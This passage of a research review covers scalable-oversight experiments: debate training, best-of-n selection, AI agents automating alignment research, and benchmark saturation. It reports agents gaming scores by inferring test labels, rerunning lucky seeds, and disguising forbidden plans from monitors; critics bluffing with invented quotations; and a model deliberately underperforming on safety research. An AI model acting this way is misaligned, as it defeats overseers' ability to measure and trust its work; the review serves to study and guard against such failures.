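Bob's standard prompt said to confirm right answers and to raise only errors that changed the result. Another version asked for the strongest evidence against Alice. Bob ended up behaving the same way with either prompt, because Bob received a reward for every vote against Alice. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later.

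Results from comparisons that use fixed models may not hold once the models are trained. Elasky and colleagues found that one of their judges benefited from a critic that was free to agree. That benefit may disappear if training rewards the critic only when the judge rejects the answer. An experimenter could try to preserve it by rewarding the critic when the judge's verdict is correct, but this requires an answer key.

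Training also overrode instructions to deceive. When the prompt told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, accuracy started much lower but eventually reached a similar peak. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. They call this a mild test, because a model that has learned to pursue a bad goal may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

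### Weaker judges and longer critiques

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline deteriorated faster. Debate also became less reliable because Bob learned to bluff by inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the question.

When Alice was allowed a rebuttal, the weakened judge's verdicts stayed closer to the truth, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched the result with the normal judge and no rebuttal. A rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals with fixed models, so someone relying on their results might have dropped the turn that later proved useful. In the rebuttals, Alice used capital letters and accused Bob of dishonesty, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal.

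The word limit on Bob seems to have been essential. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques grew longer and the judge, which favoured length, decided against Alice on almost every question. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects every answer, Alice gets the same reward for right and wrong answers and can't learn from it. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

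A limit of 150 words also restricts honest criticism, because a subtle error in a long proof may take more than that to explain, especially to a weak judge. The method therefore depends on choosing a limit that hinders false criticism more than true criticism, and the right limit may differ between tasks.

Another experiment suggests that the judge is a bottleneck. The researchers trained Bob with the answer key while keeping Alice's model fixed. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the correct verdict.

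### A critic that learned false attacks

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and got a less reassuring result. Their agent and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the questions came from MATH, an older set of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and another copy of Qwen in the others. With Llama, the weaker judge, debate produced a more accurate agent than training without a critic, but a less accurate one than training on the answer key. With Qwen as the judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart.

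Meanwhile, the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emphatic language. In a longer, four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final speech, when the agent could no longer reply.

The agent still improved because the training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that receive more reward than the average. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the agent loses most of the time, but right answers still receive more reward on average. Training can therefore work with a much too strict judge, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

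Both groups care mainly about the agent's first answer. Kenton and colleagues accept even a dishonest Bob if Alice's answers improve. By that standard, both studies favour debate over a lone agent when the judge is weaker. But worsening verdicts are still a warning, because right answers may eventually lose their advantage, and nobody would notice without an answer key.

### Why the two experiments differ

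Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to saturation. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems. They think this led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens, which artificially created room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues' own agent still had to learn to solve the problems and criticise solutions.

Saturation could encourage false attacks because a critic facing right answers has little honest work to do. Suppose the judge is always correct, except that a loud attack fools it on a third of right answers:

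| Share of answers that are right | An honest critic wins | A loud critic wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 40% |

Loud attacks raise the critic's winnings by a third when half the answers are right, and quadruple them when 90% are right. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because about three-quarters of Alice's answers were right by the end, and at that rate a loud critic would have doubled its winnings.

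The evidence for word limits is more direct. Kenton's critic dominated the game when it had no word limit, even though the problems were hard. Wells's critics could write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the length of Kenton's longest critiques. Kenton's runs without a limit were preliminary, so this comparison is not a controlled test.

Judge strength also matters. Bob bluffed more when Kenton's group weakened their judge. In the Wells experiment, false attacks developed more slowly against the stronger judge, which slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

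The critic spoke last in both Wells formats and in Kenton's main experiment, so speaking last doesn't produce the failure on its own. However, a word limit leaves less room to exploit the last turn.

Word limits look like the most important difference, and saturation seems to make the problem worse. A simple experiment could test this by training the same models on easy and hard problems, each with and without a word limit. Each combination would need several runs, because one random seed can mislead, as Zhou's Gemma runs show. The published Wells results come from a single seed.

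### When the theory favours honesty and training doesn't find it

A debater can hide a mistake by splitting an argument into so many parts that finding the faulty one is harder than answering the original question. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the error. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes different rules to prevent this. One agent, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses the claim it thinks the estimator is most wrong about, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. The estimator has to give sensible probabilities but doesn't have to locate the error.

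The proof shows that the rules reward honesty, even if both agents have similar computing power, at an equilibrium where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. It assumes that arguments don't depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained real models under these rules. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the claims were about answers to QuALITY questions. Larger models checked the simplest claims by majority vote. The estimator was trained to match its probabilities to those checks, while the prover was rewarded for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, and the prover's model changed every fifth round.

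The protocol consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. Either the provers learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or both models settled into exchanges that conveyed little information. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may not reach an equilibrium even if that equilibrium rewards honesty.

This conclusion is a sound warning about the theory, which doesn't explain how the models reach the equilibrium. The experiment is much weaker evidence against the protocol itself. A one-billion-parameter model may be unable to divide a claim about a long story sensibly, and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. The prover also received at most 20 updates, which is very little training. Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't merely a matter of scale, but to show that, they would need to find the same failure in much more capable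 models.

### Best-of-n as a substitute for training

Training runs are expensive and unstable, so it would be useful to predict their results. Gould and colleagues, in their 2026 study for the research group Arcadia Alignment, used best-of-n selection on both sides of a debate as a cheaper test:

1. The agent writes 50 solutions to a question, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
2. The judge reads each solution with each critique and gives the probability that the solution is right.
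3. For each solution, the experimenter calculates the average score it would get if the critic drew *m* critiques and used the most damaging one.
4. The experimenter then calculates how likely each solution is to win if the agent draws *n* solutions and submits the one with the highest score from step 3.
5. The answer key shows how often the winning solution would be right.

The experimenter can vary *n* and *m* without generating anything new. With a pool of *N* solutions ranked from 1 (lowest score) to *N* (highest), best-of-*n* picks the solution ranked *r* with probability (*r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

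A small example shows how this works. Suppose there are two solutions, each with two critiques, and the judge gives these scores:

| | No critique | First critique | Second critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Wrong solution | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With no critic, the wrong solution scores higher. Best-of-2 picks the higher-scoring solution three times out of four, so the agent is right 25% of the time. With a critic that picks a critique at random, the right solution scores 0.65 on average and the wrong one 0.5, so the agent is right 75% of the time. If the critic also uses best-of-2, the scores fall to about 0.63 and 0.35. The gap is wider, but the agent is still right 75% of the time. Adding a critic can therefore make the agent much more accurate even when optimising that critic has no further effect on accuracy.

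Arcadia Alignment found much the same in real debates. Its main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both agent and critic, and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B as judge. The team chose 28 questions that Sonnet got right on at most 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement. The questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

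| Task | Selecting on the judge's score alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Accuracy fell as approval rose | Reduced judge hacking and raised accuracy | Raised accuracy further |
| Grid puzzles | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Raised accuracy | Raised accuracy further |
| Lean proofs | Judge hacking appeared | Reduced judge hacking and raised accuracy | Lowered accuracy |

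On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal made the judge more willing to accept solutions, but the selected solutions became less accurate. The prompt forbade the agent to concede, so it may have defended invalid proofs well enough to convince the judge, which couldn't run the proof checker. Giving the agent more thinking tokens worked better than debate on these proofs, though not on the other two tasks.

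Optimising either the critic or the rebuttal made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. This is surprising, because the case for debate training depends on the critic improving as the agent does. It also appears to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who concluded that the critic has to train alongside the agent after their preliminary runs with unchanging critics did no better than training without a critic.

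The conflict may come partly from the method. The unoptimised critic in the best-of-n study is an average over 50 critiques, which is much less noisy than the single critique a judge would normally see. A follow-up comment that measured the two effects separately reported that averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging critique helped very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Best-of-10 also can't imitate training, where an agent has thousands of steps to learn how to beat an unchanging critic. The researchers say their results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, and that harder questions or stronger optimisation of the agent might show a benefit.

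In one of their examples, selecting damaging critiques produced one that used a false calculation to convince the judge, correctly, that a program was wrong. The problem involves a random walk on a tree. In a simple case, the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row and moves until it has visited both ends. Reaching the first end takes one step, and getting from there to the other end takes four on average, so the answer is 5. The agent's program gives 6. The weak critique also gave 6 and reported no error in this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The strong critique gave 4 as the correct answer, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, and the program is wrong on that input, but the critic's figure is wrong too. A false calculation stated with the same confidence might be equally effective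 at convincing the judge that a correct program is wrong.

Best-of-n is cheap only compared with training the most capable models. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, one question takes about 52,500 model calls and costs about $500, plus about $3 for the judge. At that price, 28 questions would cost about $14,000, whereas Wells and colleagues estimated $250 for a 100-step training run with their smaller open model. However, best-of-n lets researchers study models whose weights they can't train, and change the amount of optimisation after collecting the data.

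Its most serious limitation is that it treats every question separately. During training, a model can learn one trick that works on thousands of questions, such as writing approving remarks in the judge's voice, and then use it everywhere. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their questions, the agent learned to win over the judge faster, and this skill carried over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

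Arcadia Alignment regards success under best-of-n as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. It may not even be necessary, because best-of-n can only choose among things a model already does fairly often, while training can teach a critic to find errors that it almost never finds at the start. A protocol that fails under best-of-n because its critic misses such errors might still work after training.

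## Searching for the protocol that scores best on a benchmark

AI agents have made it easy for a researcher to try hundreds of methods and keep the one that scores highest. Anthropic has published two studies of this kind of search, one on weak-to-strong supervision and one on safety training.

### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 Wen and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find the best way to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Each agent had its own workspace, which contained no correct labels, and shared a forum and a code store with the others. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR of each submission.

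The strong model had to judge which of two chat replies people prefer on one testbed, whether a maths solution is right on another, and whether a program is right on the third. The agents searched only on the chat testbed, because on the other two they kept finding ways to score well without using either the weak teacher or the strong model's own knowledge.

The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences in five days, while the two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven. The agents used 800 agent-hours at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison is uneven because the two people had 112 hours between them, assuming eight-hour days, and were tuning published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

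The agents did better when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas, and according to Anthropic their best PGR was a little under three times the human score.

The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail had a PGR of 0.93. In simplified form, it works like this:

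1. The program shows the strong model each pair of replies in both orders, and searches the model's internal activations for a signal that reverses when the order does. Finding the signal takes no labels, but it could mean either "better" or "worse". The program picks the meaning that agrees with the weak teacher on most pairs.
2. The strong model trains on the weak labels, and sees more of the pairs on which the teacher and the internal signal agree.
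3. The program makes small random changes to the model's weights and moves towards the changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent. Suppose the model gives the first reply a 0.9 chance of being better, and after a swap gives the new first reply 0.2. The two answers nearly agree, and the consistency score is 0.9. A model that gives 0.9 to whichever reply comes first scores only 0.2.
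4. The program repeats all this with 16 random seeds and averages the predictions, leaving out extreme ones.

Most of the information here comes from the strong model. This is a legitimate way to get a high PGR, but it works only if that model can already distinguish better replies from worse ones.

### How far the gains travelled

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' best methods to the maths and coding testbeds, changing only their settings. The top method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where the human score was about half that. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse on code. This second method relied heavily on the answers the strong model gives before any training, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

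The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, corrects the labels using the strong model's own preferences, and repeats this as the model improves. It gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The researchers found that the model's preferences between replies were too slight to correct many labels, and suspect that they elicited them too crudely.

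Anthropic's summary calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. It shows that a method can recover most of the performance gap between two small models yet make no detectable difference to a large model.

### Four ways of gaming the score

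None of the researchers predicted the ways in which the agents would game the testbeds:

- **Dataset shortcuts.** Besides picking the most common answer to each maths problem, agents sorted programs by which model had probably written them, and worked out which groups were more often correct.
- **Lucky seeds.** One agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.
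- **Inferring test labels.** Agents changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score rose or fell. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.
- **Running the code.** Agents wrote tests for the programs and ran them, so neither the weak teacher nor the strong student had to judge anything.

When the researchers patched the testbeds, the agents found new hacks. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified these entries.

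**Capping submissions** helped only when the cap was extremely tight, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions and the same hacks appeared, partly because a cap limits only what an agent can learn from the server. Running a program or finding the most common answer requires no submissions, and inferring five labels requires only a few. Reducing the number of entries also reduces the effect of luck only slowly. The luckiest of 1,000 equally good entries scores 3.24 standard errors too high on average, and the luckiest of 100 still scores 2.51 too high.

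A cap on submissions doesn't guarantee that agents will use them sensibly, either. A commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), a post by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, had given Claude 20 submissions for an image-processing task. Claude was told that the real goal was a hidden test set and warned not to overfit the scores it could see, but it still used its last 13 submissions on one algorithm with different random seeds.

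The out-of-distribution split, the part of the test set that differed from the training data, consisted of competition problems from another source for maths and harder problems for code. It would catch a method that had memorised features of the training questions. But the shortcuts could still work on it, because the most common answer to a competition problem is also usually right, and a program's likely author can still be a clue to its quality when the problem is harder. The agents' scores also included results on this split, so the agents were selecting methods partly by their performance on it throughout the search.

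### A second study with harder targets to game

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents search for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The ten included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents were improving safety training, not oversight, but the study is informative here because its designers changed much of what had gone wrong in April.

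| | April: weak-to-strong supervision | August: ten alignment failures |
|---|---|---|
| What agents submit | Predictions for the test questions | A trained model, which a separate program tests |
| Score | PGR on one dataset | Combined score on three to five benchmarks |
| Protection against cheating | Patches, and disqualification afterwards | A monitor approves the code before training, and another reads the transcripts afterwards |
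| Side effects | Not part of the score | Rejection for a significant loss on any of three capability tests |
| Tests beyond the search | Two other testbeds and one production model | A hidden benchmark, simulated conversations and larger models |

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed, and its combined score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't win by neglecting one benchmark. Agents also had to describe each method in writing before seeing its result, which kept them from inventing a rationale afterwards.

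For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared under Petri for almost every failure and conversation length. In Petri, one AI invents adversarial conversations and an AI judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Petri was not used to select these methods, so it is the most independent of the three tests.

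Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is processing), the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On one related benchmark it widened the gap by 11.9%, and on another it closed 2.0% of the gap. Three teams that each optimised for one jailbreak benchmark also produced winners with almost no average gain on the others.

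Even with several benchmarks, the top of the leaderboard was a poor guide to behaviour in Petri:

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Untrained | Lowest-ranked method | Middle-ranked method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. The researchers caution that they tested only four methods for each of two failures. The gains may have levelled off because the benchmarks provided no further useful signal, or because the small models were close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

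The checks for side effects were useful but too lenient. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every drop passed the check because, with 200 prompts, it could detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. A single drop might be noise, but if training had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be one in 1,024. The methods therefore probably made the models worse at following instructions.

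Refusals were a larger problem. In a separate run, agents reduced ten kinds of harm at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring entry got 48.0 but failed because it refused too many harmless requests. The best accepted entry got 21.6, and every entry that scored between the two failed for the same reason. Without the check for refusals, the search would have selected a less helpful model because its score was more than twice as high.

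Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score. Only one cheating entry reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The true rate may be higher, since *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) cites evidence that benchmarks overstate how well monitors work because they use fairly short transcripts and a narrow range of hacks.

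Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than April's production trial, but here the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

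The report's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. All ten failures already had accepted benchmarks, and the paper contrasts them with scalable oversight, where success is harder to measure.

### People do it too

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

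To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% confidence interval, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average through luck.

Companies with more models on the site also collected more of its visitors' questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but readers don't need to trust their motives to accept the result of the experiment with identical copies.

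### Should safety research have more scores to raise?

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues for turning safety research into tasks with a score to raise. AI companies are automating capabilities research this way, and safety research will fall behind unless someone does the same for it. Because anyone can check the score, people can delegate such tasks even to models they don't trust. A broad benchmark would also give companies a reason to compete, and would help reveal a model that deliberately underperforms on safety research, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra doing. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to choose the measures, and that some questions are hard to measure, such as whether a technique will keep working on smarter models.

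Marks (2025) makes a more specific proposal in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. Researchers would build models with known hidden faults and judge an auditing tool by how much it helps an AI agent find them. Marks argues that without a measure of progress, a field can't tell which of its approaches are working, and newcomers don't know what to work on.

Richard Ngo replied that major advances change which questions matter, so nobody can specify beforehand what they should improve. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment, and expects a bad metric to misdirect them. Marks agreed that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" but defended his own as a good one. Ryan Greenblatt liked the proposal but worried that the test models would be unlike the cases he fears most, because current models are bad at keeping their aims secret. Building even one good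 test model also takes months of work. Marks estimated that an earlier one took 8 to 12 person-months, though he thought he could now make another in 1.5 to 3.

Bowkis and colleagues raise a deeper objection. Deploying an advanced AI to find out whether it is aligned isn't safe, so every benchmark is a proxy. Someone still has to judge what a high score implies about the real system, and there are no known correct answers to check that judgement against. Automating the measurable part produces more results for people to interpret without making them easier to interpret.

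One of Arcadia Impact's case studies suggests that giving agents a score can even hinder them. The team asked the agents to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that would survive further training. The benchmark was saturated from the start, so the agents devised harder tests and found a method that worked. The team considers this by far the most successful of its three runs, and a rerun went much the same way. In another run, an AI judge scored a blog post. The agents worked out that the scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed.

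But selecting on a score doesn't always encourage cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the software guiding a research agent and selected versions by their grades. The researchers checked for hacks on 38 programming tasks of a kind that hadn't counted towards the grade. The original agent hacked on 55% of them, the last version on 32%, and an agent designed by people on 39%.

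Marks and Ngo agree that a bad metric does harm, but they disagree about whether anyone can build a good one yet. For familiar failures such as sycophancy, the August study is reasonable evidence that several benchmarks together can guide a search towards real improvements. The evidence for oversight is weaker, and the best so far is a high PGR that carried over unevenly. More benchmarks would still be useful, as long as researchers treat a high score as a reason to test a method further and not as proof that it works.

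### Safeguards

Agents can't infer labels by changing one answer at a time if they have to submit a model or program that runs on questions they never see. The August study required this, but its agents could still gain from lucky reruns. To prevent that, the evaluator could choose the random seeds, run each leading method several times and rank methods by their average score. Resubmitting unchanged code would then add another run to the method's average instead of giving the agent another chance at a lucky score.

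To detect dataset shortcuts, Wen and colleagues recommend trying the final method on entirely new datasets. These should come from a different process as well as contain different questions. An easy control for weak-to-strong supervision is to shuffle the weak teacher's labels and run the method again. A method that picks the most common answer or runs the code will score just as well as before, which shows that it never used the supervision.

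Checks for side effects need enough questions to detect a loss that matters. Under the August study's rule, detecting a five-point drop in instruction-following would take roughly six times as many prompts, though comparing the two models prompt by prompt would require fewer.

Singh and colleagues recommend that public leaderboards publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. The equivalent for a paper on oversight is to report how many prompts, methods and seeds the researchers tried, and the scores of those they rejected.

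Monitors should read both the code and the transcripts, since some agents in the August study tried to disguise a forbidden plan in the description they submitted for review. *Takes on automating alignment* (2026) also suggests planting decoys, such as a file of fake answers that no legitimate method would open. A decoy can't reveal a shortcut that breaks no rule, like choosing the most common answer, so a person still has to work out why the winning method scores well.

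## Saturation: when the questions become too easy to separate protocols

A benchmark can also lose its value when nobody is trying to beat it, because models improve until its questions are easy for them. Most benchmarks compare models, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines such a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and are also near the highest score yet reached. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation.

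One study calculated a saturation index for 60 text benchmarks. Let *R* be the gap between the best and fifth-best models, divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is *e*<sup>−*R*²</sup>, so it equals 1 when the two models tie. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, meaning the gap was at most about 0.6 standard errors. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old. The difference between the age groups is not significant, but many benchmarks evidently saturate within two years.

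The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the index counts questions. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, it treats a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so a test of 1,000 questions counts as having about 32. If the best model scores 95% on that test and the fifth scores 90%, the index is 0.56, but with the real number of questions it would be almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the real numbers, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the benchmarks' order changed little. Larger tests also appeared less saturated, partly because of the formula.

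An oversight benchmark can stop separating protocols while their scores are still well below the maximum. Elasky and colleagues found that debate's lead over consultancy on programming problems shrank when they used a larger judge. When they also simplified that judge's prompt, debate had a macro-F1 of 0.839 and consultancy 0.820, and the difference was no longer significant.

### When a question is useful

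A question can test oversight only if the judge alone tends to get it wrong, the agent can get it right, and the experimenter knows the truth. Progress in AI moves all three boundaries:

- **The judge** solves more questions alone, so the easier ones stop being useful.
- **The agent** can answer harder questions, which makes new ones usable. But it also makes fewer mistakes on the old ones, which leaves the judge fewer to catch.
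- **The truth** becomes harder to establish as the questions get harder. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio AI said that models now match or beat the experts on many biology benchmarks. The answer keys record expert consensus, which models predict better than any single expert does. Writing harder questions doesn't help, because at the frontier of a field there is no consensus to use as a key.

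The number of useful questions, those the agent can solve and the judge can't, can be much smaller than the benchmark. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one agent solved 73.7% of 976 programming problems and its judge solved 65.2%. If the agent could solve everything the judge could, only 8.5% of the problems, or 83, were useful. On 120 grid puzzles, another agent solved 62.5% and its judge 12.5%, so at least 60 were useful. The smaller benchmark may therefore contain almost as many useful questions. These counts are rough, because a judge can solve a problem and still misjudge someone else's solution.

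### How much room is left

Suppose a protocol removes half of a judge's errors and introduces none. If the judge starts at 60% accuracy, accuracy rises to 80%, a gain of 20 points. If the judge starts at 95%, accuracy rises to 97.5%, a gain of only 2.5 points, although the protocol removes the same share of errors.

With 100 questions, the smaller gain of 2.5 points is undetectable. Even if both conditions use the same questions, their results would differ on only two or three. An exact test needs at least six differences, all in the same direction, for significance at the 5% level. An 80% chance of getting six requires about 40 questions when the judge starts at 60%, and more than 300 when the judge starts at 95%. The number rises further if the protocol also makes some correct verdicts wrong. For example, correcting 3.5% of all verdicts and making 1% wrong gives the same 2.5-point gain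 but requires about 560 questions.

Verdicts that a protocol changes from right to wrong can even reverse a ranking. If a protocol corrects 30% of wrong verdicts and spoils 10% of right ones, it lowers accuracy once the judge alone is right more than 75% of the time. An experimenter who repeats an old comparison with a better judge may therefore conclude that debate doesn't work, when only the judge's unaided accuracy has changed.

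### Wrong labels create a false ceiling

Some of the remaining room may not exist. Suppose a share *e* of the labels in a right-or-wrong test are wrong, and the judge's errors are unrelated to them. A judge with true accuracy *a* then has a measured accuracy of:

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With 4% of labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 96%. Judges with true accuracies of 95% and 97.5% score 91.4% and 93.7%, so the gap between them shrinks only from 2.5 points to 2.3. But better judging can raise the second score by only 2.3 points, not the 6.3 that separate it from 100%. Researchers could spend months trying to improve a protocol that already scores close to the limit.

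Label errors in real benchmarks aren't random, and they can affect one protocol more than another. When Elasky and colleagues audited BigCodeBench, they found 552 ambiguous specifications and 358 faulty tests. One test required three files in the same folder to all be named "txt", which no file system allows. A critic who knows a program will fail such a test can win by pointing this out, even if the program does what the instructions ask. The team argues that label errors therefore harm debate more than consultancy, which has no critic to reward for finding them.

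Scoring against a correct answer key can also miss failures of oversight. In the team's trial debates on mathematics, one agent gave the right final number but never justified the main step, and the critic accepted the step without checking it. Under the answer key, this is scored as a success for oversight.

### From QuALITY to ARC-AGI-2

Researchers have moved to harder questions as models have improved. The table lists the main datasets in roughly the order researchers adopted them for oversight experiments.

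| Dataset | Questions | How well models do |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long stories | In 2024 a model judge scored 92.5% with the story and 48% without it |
| GSM8K | School maths | Qwen3-4B, a small model, solves about 93% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Leading models now succeed |
| MATH | Competition maths | Largely saturated for Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Problems like the AIME | Harder competition maths | A small judge solves 67%, and a trained agent 77% |
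| CodeContests+ | Competitive programming | Five models from early 2026 or before solve 52% to 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grid puzzles | Four models from early 2026 or before solve 13% to 63% |

Elasky and colleagues count graduate-level science, which GPQA tests, among the things that both leading and open models can now do. Kenton and colleagues say that the Qwen model had little left to learn on MATH as a solver, critic or judge.

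The figures for the last two datasets probably understate what models can do now. The best Google and Anthropic agents in those experiments were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and both companies have since released stronger models. QuALITY has lasted longer because its difficulty comes from hiding the story from the judge. Even a better judge can't know what happens in a story it hasn't read, unless the story was in its training data. But QuALITY tests only how well debaters pass on evidence.

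### High average scores can hide unreliable answers

A model that is right 97% of the time may still fail unpredictably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details but keep the logic. The researchers asked each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each of a family's four questions four times.

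| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every try. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on the single-try score and by 29.4 on the stricter one. The stricter score is also noisier, so its advantage in separating the models is smaller than the larger lead suggests. If the two models' errors are independent, the lead is about 2.2 times its margin of error on the single-try score and 3.4 times on the stricter one. The top two models are too close to separate on either score.

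The same method could keep a nearly saturated oversight benchmark useful for longer. An experimenter would reword each question, repeat the protocol and count only the questions on which every verdict was right. But a higher consistency score doesn't always mean a safer judge. Suppose two judges are each right on 98% of verdicts. One makes its errors at random, and over 16 repeats it is right every time on only 72% of questions. The other always fails on the same 2% and so scores 98%. A majority vote would remove most of the random errors, while an agent in training could learn to exploit the fixed ones. The experimenter should therefore report the questions a judge always gets wrong separately from those it gets wrong only sometimes. In the exam, each kind of question accounted for about half of the shortfall.

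The exam would make a poor test of human oversight, since people working alone got 91% of the original questions right. It might work with a weak model as the judge, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which was right on only 69% of single tries. But if GPT-6.2 Astra were the agent and answered each question once, the judge would have only about 12 wrong answers to catch.

### Making a benchmark hard again

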